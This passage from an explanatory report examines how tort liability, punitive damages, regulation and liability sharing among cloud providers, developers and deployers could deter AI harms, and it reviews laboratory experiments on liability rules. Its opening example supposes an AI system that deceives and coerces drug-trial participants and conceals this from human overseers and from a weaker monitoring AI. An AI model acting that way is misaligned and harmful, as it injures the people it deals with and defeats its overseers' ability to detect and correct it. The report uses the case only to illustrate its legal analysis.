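In his main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and conceals this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

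The general formula, which Weil gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award. N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages and CT is the total compensable harm, so CP/CT is 1/100. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries. Every injury in the drug trial has the same cause, so EP/EA is 1 and the formula gives $20 million.

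The last term matters when injuries differ. If 50 participants had instead suffered from an ordinary dosing error with an EP of 0.2, the average EP would be 0.6. Each coerced participant would receive about $33 million, and each participant harmed by the dosing error about $7 million. The total would still be $2 billion, but more of it would go to the participants whose injuries revealed the dangerous behaviour.

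Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The drug-trial award achieves that only if a near miss is certain to happen. A developer that saw a one-in-ten chance of a near miss would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk worth $2 billion. The formula could correct for this, because Weil defines CT as expected harm. Estimated before the trial began, CT would be only $1 million, and the total award would rise to $20 billion. But Weil also describes estimating CT as working out how much harm the system actually did, and the $2 billion award follows that reading.

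American law is an obstacle to either award. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which few plaintiffs could prove in an AI case. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could change this rule, because punitive damages are meant to correct for compensation that deters too little. The constitutional limit is harder to remove, because states cannot override it by statute. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensatory damages. He notes that some precedents support high multiples.

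Estimating N is also very difficult. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% rather than 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil suggests testing, for each route to disaster, whether a model is capable of taking it and how likely it would be to do so, then adding up the results to get a lower bound. He also argues that any policy to reduce AI risk needs an estimate like this, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the system failed. This advantage is limited, because Weil says elsewhere that the jury should estimate the risk from what the developer knew, or should have known, at the time. The failure can help experts decide which routes to examine, but it should not raise their estimate of the probability.

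The proposal also fails against disasters that give no warning. Weil accepts that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. Companies might also suppress the small incidents without making the large ones less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on the formula to prevent it, because reducing minor injuries doesn't reduce N. That works as long as some minor injuries still reach court, but a developer that eliminated all of them would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its model remained.

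Punitive damages deter a developer only to the extent that it can pay them. A company with $60 million loses no more from a $2 billion award than from a $60 million award, so very large awards would mainly influence the largest developers and cloud providers. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests that legislatures could also require insurance and put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

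### When it pays not to test

Developers may prefer not to run the kind of tests that Weil wants juries to use. If a company's staff discover a danger, plaintiffs can use their findings to show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, as it has discouraged makers of toxic substances.

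An invented example shows when this happens. A $100,000 test always detects a flaw that one model in ten has. Releasing a flawed model carries a 20% chance of causing $50 million in harm, or $10 million on average. Repairing the flaw costs $4 million.

- The developer skips the test.
  - The model has no flaw (90%), and the developer pays nothing.
  - The model has the flaw (10%). Victims struggle to prove their case and win three times in ten, so the developer expects to pay $3 million.
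  - Average cost: $300,000.
- The developer runs the test for $100,000.
  - The model has no flaw (90%), and the developer pays nothing more.
  - The model has the flaw (10%). If the developer releases it anyway, victims win nine times in ten with the help of the test results, and punitive damages double the award. The expected payment is $18 million, so the developer spends $4 million on the repair.
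  - Average cost: $500,000.

Testing is worthwhile for society because it costs $500,000 on average and prevents $1 million of expected harm, but the developer skips it because doing so saves $200,000. The developer would have to make the repair if it had a record of the test results, and it can avoid this by never creating one. With these numbers, it would test only if victims of an untested model won in court more than half the time.

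The same reasoning applies to logs. A developer that releases a model's weights openly has no record of who used the model, so victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation can give developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release, especially under strict liability. Under negligence, the developer must also consider that a jury may find the open release careless. A cloud provider that fears being sued might likewise keep fewer logs.

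Switching to strict liability would not solve the problem. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase awards, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become more damaging because the plaintiff would need little else. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for and disclose harms, or that didn't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for that failure. In the invented example, doubling damages for a developer that skipped the test would raise the cost of skipping it to $600,000, so the developer would test.

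A presumption against companies that keep no records could have the same effect. If it doubled the victims' success rate to six in ten, skipping the test would again cost $600,000. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) provides some precedent. Ramakrishnan cites it as a case in which the court reversed the burden of proof on causation. Two people had drowned in a hotel pool, and the hotel's failure to provide a lifeguard was also why nobody could say how it happened.

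Protected disclosure would stop plaintiffs from using test results that a company reports, but it wouldn't give the developer in the example a reason to pay for a test. The developer could find the flaw, release the model anyway and expect to pay $3 million, which is less than the repair would cost, so the test wouldn't change what it does. Protection is more useful when repairs are cheap but imperfect. If the repair cost $1 million and removed four fifths of the danger, an unprotected developer would still avoid testing, because plaintiffs could use its findings when the remaining danger caused harm. A protected developer would test and make the repair.

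How strongly these incentives affect AI developers is uncertain. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that many AI labs are not transparent enough about their safety measures and testing, but commercial secrecy could explain this just as well as fear of lawsuits. Test results can also help a defendant. In its answer to a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI relied on its pre-release testing and its published safety scorecard. Such a record helps against a negligence claim if the results are good, so developers that expect bad results have the most reason to avoid testing.

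### Uncertain causes and late harm

Weil thinks plaintiffs will often fail to prove causation, because nobody can trace an injury back through the model to a missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crew member had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier, and the ship's captain didn't turn back to search for him. The court awarded full damages, although a search might well have failed. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

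Courts have also found ways to assign liability when any of several companies might have caused the harm. DES, a drug for pregnant women, injured some of their daughters many years later, when the daughters often couldn't identify the manufacturer. California's highest court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. If three developers with equal shares might each have supplied the model that broke into the hotel's system, each would pay a third of the damages. The hotel would be compensated, but each developer's incentive to prevent the harm would be weaker than the total damages suggest. A developer that spent money to prevent $3 million of harm would save only $1 million in damages, and its two rivals would save the rest.

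Delay weakens the incentive further. If there is a 60% chance that the developer will have closed before a court can order it to pay, it will choose B in the four-option example under both strict liability and negligence. Its managers may care even less, since they may have left by then. A delay between the harm and the judgment also creates the problem Ramakrishnan calls gambling for resurrection. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive it, because it has little to lose if it causes a second disaster.

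### Regulation before harm or liability after it

Shavell's four considerations in choosing between liability and safety regulation point in different directions for AI.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than regulators, as AI developers do about their models, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. Weil adds that a regulator must decide how strict to be while experts still disagree about the danger, whereas damages depend on the injuries that actually occur. But developers don't fully understand the risks either, and they have reasons not to find out. Outside experts can't easily fill this gap, because many of the leading independent testing groups employ former staff of the developers and rely on the developers for access. A regulator could still require tests and disclosure without knowing the best level of care. The regulator is at less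 of a disadvantage with a cloud provider that only rents out processors, because the regulator can specify identity checks and logs without understanding how a model works.

Alphabet or Anthropic could compensate the hotel many times over, so liability can work for ordinary accidents involving large companies. Shavell's reasoning favours regulation for catastrophes, and for small companies that could cause far more damage than they could pay for.

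The chance that a company will be sued also varies. A customer injured by a chatbot usually knows which company supplied it. Victims of an attack that used an openly released or stolen model may never learn whose model was used, and when losses are spread over many people, each may be too small to sue over. These problems are further reasons for regulation, including requirements that cloud providers keep the records that would make a later lawsuit possible.

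Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator must also supervise companies that would never have caused any. That is a good reason to rely on liability for the thousands of businesses that deploy AI. The reason is weaker for the most advanced models, where a regulator would need to supervise only a few developers and cloud providers.

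Under regulation alone, a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may carry on too much of the activity. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

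In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety rules might be premature and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks regulation before harm occurs is urgent, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. Weil still wants to rely mainly on liability, since nobody knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, but he would require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer that could persuade neither an insurer nor its investors to cover the risk would not be allowed to deploy the model, so even Weil's proposal would sometimes block a model before it hurt anyone.

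## Models of liability shared by cloud providers, developers and deployers

The earlier calculations mostly involved one company that could prevent the harm. In the AI supply chain, the cloud provider, the developer and the deployer can each reduce the risk, so courts and legislatures also have to decide which of them should pay. Their decision sometimes makes no difference to safety, because companies that do business with each other can shift liability through their prices.

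### When it matters who pays

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law holds responsible. Suppose the developer in the four-option example sells its agent to a single travel agency, and only the agency is liable for harm to hotels. The agency expects to pay $2 million in damages if the developer follows plan B and $500,000 if it follows plan C, so it will pay up to $1.5 million more for an agent made under plan C. Plan C costs the developer only $1 million more than plan B, so the developer chooses it.

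If the law makes the developer liable instead, the developer chooses C in its own interest and adds $500,000 to its price to cover the damages it expects to pay. The agency pays more for the agent but no longer expects to pay damages. Safety and profits are the same whichever party is liable.

This only works if the agency knows which plan the developer follows. If it can't tell, it will pay the same price for any agent, and the developer saves money by choosing plan A. Making the developer liable leads it to choose plan C again.

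The agency also has to be able to pay. If it has only $10 million to lose, its expected liability is $500,000 under plan A and $200,000 under plan B, so it would offer at most $300,000 for an improvement that costs $1 million. The developer again chooses A.

Negotiation can fail too. A developer may sell the same model to thousands of deployers on standard terms, and no single deployer will pay for an improvement that benefits all of them. The hotel can't negotiate with anyone because it doesn't know it will be a victim.

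The main obstacle for a cloud provider that only rents out processors is its limited information about customers' precautions. If the provider were liable, it could raise prices to cover the damages it expected to pay, but it could offer discounts only for precautions it could observe. A surcharge on every customer would reduce how much computing they bought without giving any of them a reason to be more careful.

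### Least-cost avoiders and gatekeepers

When companies can't shift liability by bargaining, a common proposal is to place it on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply. Some American courts have reasoned this way about online marketplaces. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) discusses *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), in which a California court applied strict liability to Amazon over a defective hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the customer. The court considered Amazon "well situated to take cost-effective measures" against such accidents. A federal appeals court had decided in 2019 that Amazon was not a traditional seller and so was not strictly liable. A cloud provider that resells other companies' models might face the same disagreement.

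The least-cost avoider varies from one AI accident to the next. In the PocketOS case it was the deployer, and in the hotel case it was probably the developer. If a criminal rents processors under a false name to run a stolen model, an identity check by the cloud provider may be the cheapest precaution left. A rule that always holds the same company liable will therefore be wrong in some cases, but a court that decides case by case has to compare the costs of precautions at three companies.

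A cloud provider that only rents out processors is rarely the main cause of harm, but it can sometimes stop a customer who is. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly benefit from, but might be able to prevent. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples.

Gatekeeper liability makes most sense under four conditions:

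- Penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter enough.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene.
- It can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.
- Wrongdoers can't avoid it by using another gatekeeper or doing without one.

By these standards, holding a cloud provider liable looks unnecessary when the customer is a developer that can pay for the harm it causes. The case for liability is stronger when the customer is a small company or a criminal, because the provider earns money from the customer and loses little when a third party is hurt. The provider can check identities and respond to complaints fairly cheaply, but it often can't tell what a customer is running, and a customer it turns away may go to a competitor.

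### One developer and many deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to one AI model to several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
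2. Each deployer negotiates an access fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

At first, only deployers pay for accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations. A deployer's cost per sale, before the access fee, is

a + b/N^β

where N is its total safety level. This combines the deployer's own data with the developer's, which count for less because they are less relevant to the deployer's business. Safety data cannot reduce a, which includes ordinary production costs. The accident penalty, b, sets the size of the cost that data can reduce, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulate.

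The deployer adds data until the last unit costs as much as it saves. Let λ be the price of a unit of data and A the amount by which the deployer's profit falls when its cost per sale rises by one. One more unit of data then saves βbA/N^(β+1). Setting this equal to λ gives the safety level the deployer wants:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If β is 1, this safety level is the square root of bA/λ. Doubling the accident penalty then raises the safety level by about 41% and reduces preventable accidents by about 29%. If β is one half, the same change raises the safety level by 59% but reduces accidents by only 21%, because each unit of data has less effect.

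The 41% increase applies to the total safety level. If the total was 100 and the developer's data supplied 40, the total rises to 141 while the developer still supplies 40, so the deployer's own contribution rises from 60 to about 101, or by 69%. As long as deployers add data of their own, the developer's work is valuable because it saves them the cost of collecting data, and that saving depends on the price of data rather than the size of the fines.

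The developer may also invest too little because it receives only part of this saving through its fees. If it has the same bargaining power as each deployer, charges a flat subscription, and has data whose contribution grows only with the square root of their quantity, it invests a quarter of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for more investment, but each negotiates alone.

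Competition has the opposite effect on deployers, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. If β is 1 and ten deployers offer moderately similar products, each aims for about twice the safety level that would maximise industry profit. They may still take too little care, because industry profit doesn't include uncompensated harm to people such as the hotel's owners.

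Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. If a regulator merely divides the existing liability between the developer and the deployers, safety and profits don't change. The developer charges higher fees to cover its share. This is Coase's result again, and it relies on the developer and each deployer negotiating over both the deployer's safety work and the fee. That would be difficult if the developer couldn't see what the deployer was doing.

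New liability for the developer, on top of what deployers already pay, can raise or lower investment in safety. Suppose β is 1, the most anyone would pay for a deployer's product is $1, and costs that safety data cannot reduce are 50 cents. New liability that doubles the accident penalty and adds 10 cents to those costs raises the safety level by 26%. If it adds the same 10 cents but increases the accident penalty by only 10%, the safety level falls by 6%. Paying for accidents that training can't prevent makes the business smaller, so there is less reason to invest in making its product safer.

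Tsoy's model does not include a cloud provider, but the cost of running the AI model is part of the 50 cents. If a provider that only rents out processors became liable and passed on 5 cents of expected damages through its prices, the deployers' safety level would fall by about 5%. The total number of preventable accidents would still fall by about 5%, but only because deployers would sell about 10% less.

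Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more safety data. Tsoy also assumes that all deployers are identical and that nobody goes bankrupt. The 41% figure therefore shows how a solvent company might respond to a higher penalty for bad chatbot advice, but it doesn't apply to the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster.

### Weak rules for deployers alone

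*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that regulating only deployers can make AI less safe. The paper models minimum safety standards, not liability, for a developer and a deployer that share revenue.

In the simplest version of the model, the developer first brings a product up to some safety level and the deployer can then improve it. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If they split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each raises safety by 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

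A regulator now requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the companies were already achieving. The developer stops working on safety, because the deployer has to make up the difference or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the deployer's falls to about 0.005. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter.

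Setting standards for both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, the final safety level doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have gained from doing this safety work without regulation, but neither could rely on the other to do its share of it.

In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce safety, although very strict ones may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' model, in which standards can reduce safety, to its simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal between the companies probably matters as well. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to divide revenue before the developer does any safety work, so the developer keeps its full share even if it does none. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee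 afterwards, when a deployer can refuse to pay as much for a less safe AI system. Standards are therefore more likely to reduce safety where long-term contracts fix the developer's share in advance.

A negligence rule that applied only to deployers could have a similar effect if courts set a low standard of care. The developer would know that deployers had to meet the standard regardless of what the developer did, and could leave the safety work to them.

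### Customers who cannot pay

Hua and Spier designed their model for social networks and online marketplaces, but it can also describe a cloud provider. Suppose a provider rents processors to two kinds of customer and can't initially tell them apart. The numbers in this example are invented.

- Nine in ten customers are safe. Each gains $10,000 from using the service and has a 2% chance of causing $100,000 of harm to an outsider.
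- One in ten is harmful. It gains $14,000 and has a 22% chance of causing the same harm, so it costs outsiders $22,000 on average.

If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, making them liable is enough to deter harmful ones. A harmful customer would gain $14,000 from the service but expect to pay $22,000 in damages, so it would stay away. Liability can also work when customers can't pay in full. If each could pay about $25,000, harmful customers would value the service less than safe ones, and the provider would make more money by charging a price that only safe customers would accept.

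If customers could pay between $20,000 and about $25,000, the provider would prefer to lower its price and serve both kinds. If the provider were liable for the rest of the harm, it would raise the price and drive the harmful customers away.

If customers have less than $20,000, harmful customers value the service more than safe ones, so a higher price drives away safe customers first. The provider has to find and block the harmful ones instead. Suppose customers can pay no damages and the provider charges $10,000 for the service. Without liability, the provider earns $10,000 from each harmful customer and has no reason to look for them. With full liability, it loses $12,000 on each one, while society loses only $8,000 ($22,000 of harm minus the customer's benefit of $14,000), so the provider spends too much on searching. Making the provider liable for about 82% of the harm makes its loss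 equal to society's.

This argument for partial liability depends on counting the harmful customer's benefit as a gain to society. That is reasonable when the customer is a careless start-up, but few people would count a criminal gang's profits, and full liability is better if those are excluded. Hua and Spier also find that the best level of liability is at least as high when the provider sometimes blocks safe customers by mistake as when it never does, because the risk of losing their revenue makes it more reluctant to search.

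Hua and Spier find a weaker case for liability when the victims are buyers who understand the risk and can see how carefully a platform checks its sellers.

Hua and Spier's model fits a cloud provider badly. In the model, a platform can find a larger share of harmful customers by spending more on checks. A provider that only rents out processors can see little of what its customers run, so extra spending may achieve little beyond better identity checks. Looking more closely could also breach the provider's privacy duties, and hospitals and banks might leave if it inspected their data. The model leaves out these effects and includes only the cost of searching.

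The basic model also assumes a single platform, so a customer it blocks can do no more harm. A blocked cloud customer, however, may rent processors from another company, perhaps in another country, or buy its own. Liability for a single provider might then move the harm elsewhere instead of preventing it, so the rule would have to cover most of the market. Hua and Spier also consider competing platforms and find that the best level of liability can be lower than for a monopoly.

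In the model, harmful customers do more harm than good, so the provider should block them. But a leading developer may be careless and still very useful, so cutting it off would be excessive. It may also be one of the provider's largest customers. A provider could instead make safety tests a condition of service, but the basic model leaves out this kind of pressure because it assumes customers can't change from harmful to safe.

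*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third‐Party Goods?*, an article in the *International Economic Review*, models sellers who choose how much to invest in safety. Platform liability reduces that investment, since sellers no longer bear the full cost of harm. Making platforms liable is more likely to help consumers if the platform has little market power, and less likely if it sells its own products or the sellers are judgment-proof. Large cloud providers often sell their own AI models alongside other companies', so provider liability may not always make customers safer. It looks most useful for keeping out customers who would be dangerous anyway, and riskier where it reduces the damages a developer has to pay.

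### Who checks the AI's answer

Deployers can also prevent harm by checking an AI system's advice. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system to help choose between a safe treatment and a risky one. Sometimes the system has sound information and gives correct advice. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is right only by chance. The doctor can pay to check the advice, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but the doctor can't see how much it has spent.

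In their numerical example, a risky operation is worth 4 to the doctor. It has a 30% chance of causing the patient harm of 20, in which case the doctor would also lose 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Suppose the system's information is sound half the time and it recommends the operation. The chance of harm is then 12.5%. The table shows the doctor's expected gain, assuming a doctor who finds a hallucination cancels the operation.

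| Who is liable | Doctor doesn't check | Doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.0 | 1.87 |
| Developer | 3.5 | 2.37 |

A doctor who is liable will check the system's output, which reduces the chance of an operation that harms the patient from 12.5% to 2.5%. If the developer is liable instead, the doctor saves money by trusting the system without checking. But the developer invests in accuracy only if it is liable, because doctors won't pay more for an improvement they can't see.

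De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best liability rule may change as AI improves. With these numbers, making the doctor liable produces more total benefit until the system's information is sound about 65% of the time. Above that level, making the developer liable is better, because checking prevents less harm and the extra accuracy is worth more.

If everyone could observe the system's accuracy, holding only the doctor liable would lead both the doctor to check the right amount and the developer to invest the right amount. The developer would invest because doctors would pay more for a more accurate system, as in Coase's argument. Trustworthy public test results could therefore reduce the need for developer liability, provided the doctor could pay damages.

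De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the doctor liable unless the doctor checked the AI system, in which case the developer pays. This rule encourages doctors to check, sometimes too much, and courts need proof that they did. It also fails for very accurate systems, because doctors don't bother to check them, so the developer is never liable and has no reason to improve them. Splitting the damages is a compromise, since giving the doctor a larger share leads the doctor to check more and the developer to invest less.

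Better checking of AI output can make AI less accurate, because it reduces how much developers save in damages by improving accuracy. If a doctor catches 80% of hallucinations, an improvement in accuracy saves the developer only a fifth as much as it would if nobody checked.

The travel agency faces a similar choice when it decides whether an employee must approve each cancellation. If the agent makes a few bookings a day, approval takes little time and there is good reason to keep the agency liable. If it takes thousands of steps an hour, checking them all would take more time than it was worth, and moving liability to the developer would lose little useful supervision.

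De Chiara and colleagues also describe related work on AI liability. Chen and Hua study how liability affects a firm's investment in safety and how much control it leaves to users, while Dai and Singh (2025) study how liability and insurance payments affect doctors' use of AI. De Chiara and colleagues mention no model of a company that only rents out processors, so the case for holding such a company liable still depends on adapting models of other businesses.

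### Who pays in each model

| Model or principle | Party that should pay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Coase's bargaining argument | Any company in the chain | The companies can negotiate, observe each other's precautions and pay damages in full |
| Least-cost avoider | The company that can prevent the harm most cheaply | Bargaining fails, and a court or legislature can identify that company |
| Gatekeeper liability | A cloud provider or other third party | Penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak, and the gatekeeper can detect misconduct that it has too little reason to stop and that wrongdoers can't take elsewhere |
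| Tsoy | Developer or deployer, with the same effect on safety | They divide existing liability and negotiate over fees and safety work; new liability for the developer helps if training can prevent most of the accidents |
| Laufer and colleagues | Both developer and deployer, through minimum standards | The companies agree on how to share revenue before they invest in safety |
| Hua and Spier | The customer if it can pay enough, otherwise the platform for some or all of the remaining harm | The platform can exclude harmful customers through checks or higher prices |
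| *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third‐Party Goods?* | Usually the seller, sometimes the platform | Platform liability is more likely to help if the platform has little market power |
| De Chiara and colleagues | The deployer while checking is essential, the developer once AI is accurate enough | Deployers can't observe how much the developer invests in accuracy |

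## Laboratory experiments and surveys of firms

All these models assume that whoever controls a risk compares the cost of a precaution with the damages they expect to pay. Accident rates are a poor test of that assumption because many other things affect them. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that researchers need laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of the threat of being sued. Guerra and Parisi point out that few researchers have run such experiments, and most of the participants have been students.

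### Strict liability and negligence in the laboratory

Kornhauser and Schotter ran the first of these experiments, reported in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990). Over 35 rounds, participants chose how much to spend on reducing the chance of an accident, knowing they might have to pay for the harm under either strict liability or negligence. In theory, both rules should have produced the same care when the negligence standard was set at the optimal level.

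McAdams (1998), reviewing experiments in law and economics, reports that participants under strict liability took too much care at first and too little later. Those under negligence stayed closer to the best level of care, and their care hardly changed over the 35 rounds unless the standard was far too high. A plausible explanation is that people under negligence have a target, while those under strict liability must work out the best level themselves and may decide after several rounds without accidents that care is a waste of money. An AI developer that has gone a year without a serious incident could make the same mistake.

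In a follow-up experiment from 1992, the risk depended on the care taken by two people who couldn't bargain with each other. According to McAdams, the results mostly matched the theory. However, a negligence rule worked better when careless victims lost their right to compensation, although the theory had predicted no difference.

The 1990 experiment had no real victim, so the injurer's payment compensated no one. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with real victims. The participants were 192 undergraduates at the University of Jena in Germany, 32 in each of six sessions. An arithmetic task eliminated two people per session and made the other 30 feel they had earned their money.

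Each injurer had 40 tokens and each victim had either 30 or 50, with six tokens worth one euro. Every round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out the victim's money. The injurer could spend one token to cut the chance to 1%. Participants played two sets of five rounds. They all chose as if they were injurers and learned their real role only at the end of each set. They earned €8.65 on average.

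The table compares how often participants paid for the precaution with what the theory predicted for people who care only about their own money.

| Rule | Predicted | Observed, harm of 30 tokens | Observed, harm of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% |

With both sizes of harm combined, strict liability raised care from 50% to 66%, and negligence raised it to 70%. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance, and care didn't drift over the rounds under either. Kornhauser and Schotter may have got a different result because their participants could choose from many levels of care, whereas the Jena students could only buy the precaution or not, so they couldn't take slightly too much care.

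Liability increased protection, as predicted, but by only 16 to 20 percentage points instead of 100, partly because many students protected strangers even without liability. Students who described themselves as more selfish bought less protection only when they were not liable, which suggests that the rules mainly changed the behaviour of selfish people. Companies under pressure from investors may resemble those students more than the generous ones, in which case the average understates what liability would do.

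The stakes were also tiny. Under strict liability with a harm of 30 tokens, the precaution cost one token and saved the injurer 1.2 tokens on average, a gain of about three euro cents. A decision affected a student's pay only if the student turned out to be the injurer and a random draw picked that set of rounds for payment, so the expected gain was less than one cent. The students' failure to pay for the precaution every time is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would pass up a precaution that saved it millions.

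### Injurers who cannot pay

Angelova and colleagues found that injurers took about as much care when they couldn't compensate the victim in full as when they could. This is weak evidence against the judgment-proof problem, because the injurers in the experiment weren't poor enough for it to matter. They always had at least 35 tokens when they made a decision, and the theory predicts that anyone with at least 25 will take care under strict liability, and anyone with at least 20 under negligence. Raising the harm from 30 tokens to 50 even gave injurers more to lose, since an accident could then cost them everything they had.

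At the start, an injurer with 40 tokens facing a harm of 50 could pay 80 percent of it, much like a developer with $80 million facing a judgment for $100 million. In the four-option example, that developer would still choose plan C, while the developer with $30 million would choose to do nothing. No student in Jena was in the position of the developer with $30 million.

Jacob, Lambert and Garcia (2022), in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, found that the risk of insolvency led participants to invest too little in reducing harm. In their experiment, two firms jointly caused a harm, and each might be unable to pay its share of the damages. Which of two rules for dividing the damages worked better depended on how solvent the firms were relative to each other. A rule that suits two rich companies, such as a large cloud provider and a leading developer, may therefore work badly for the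 same provider and a start-up.

### Several injurers, and bargaining between them

In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) ran a series of experiments with over 200 participants and found that spreading liability over a group could encourage people to cause harm, and to do so alongside as many others as possible. Sometimes participants were as likely to commit a tort under a liability rule as without one.

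An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose an act earns each participant $10 and causes $30 of harm in total, however many people take part. One person acting alone would have to pay $30 in damages and so would hold back. Four people splitting the damages equally would each pay $7.50 and keep $2.50. The danger for the AI supply chain is that each company expects the others to pay most of a judgment. This danger is smaller if the harm grows with the number of companies involved, or if courts can make one company pay the whole amount.

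Coase's answer to such problems was bargaining, which experimenters have tested more thoroughly than how much care people take. McAdams describes a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which a coin toss decided which of two students would control how much money both received. The controller's best option paid the controller $11 or $12 and the other student nothing, but another option paid the pair $14 in total. The students could talk face to face and agree to share the money, and 23 of 24 pairs chose the $14. When other researchers ran a similar experiment without letting participants pay each other, none of the 12 decisions produced the highest total.

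Bargaining was less reliable among three students when each knew only their own payoffs and two of them shared control. They reached the best outcome in 9 of 15 cases. A cloud provider, a developer and a deployer are closer to that arrangement, because each knows its own costs better than the others'.

### Fines, damages and the threat of a lawsuit

Under the standard theory, a fine and an award of damages should have the same effect on care if a company loses the same amount either way. But Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2024), in *Fines versus Damages*, found that participants took less care when they faced a fine than when they faced equal damages, if the money from fines went to a good cause. Perhaps causing an accident feels less bad when the payment does some good. A company's finance department may not care where the money goes, but the result is a reason not to assume that accountability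 duties backed by fines would work as well as lawsuits for the same sums.

Rules may also influence people who learn from them what others expect. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) compared how participants behaved under strict liability, negligence and no law when an action benefited them but might cost someone else money. In some versions, enforcement was too weak for the expected damages alone to deter anyone. According to an earlier summary of the paper, liability made participants behave more considerately, and strict liability seemed to have a stronger effect than negligence.

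Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals*, report the least encouraging result for supporters of liability, from a study with no money at stake. They gave over 700 first-year law students a series of short scenarios, randomly varied the legal consequences, and asked how likely the students would be to do something risky in each. The students answered anonymously. The threat of criminal punishment made them much less willing to take the risk, but the threat of having to pay damages made no statistically significant difference.

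This failure is surprising because future lawyers should be unusually alert to the danger of a lawsuit. But people can easily give casual answers about an imaginary risk, and McAdams notes that what people say in experiments often differs from what they do when their choices affect their pay. A student with few assets also has less to fear from a civil judgment than from a criminal record, whereas a large cloud provider has billions of dollars to lose and employs lawyers to estimate what a judgment would cost.

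### Mock jurors and generative AI

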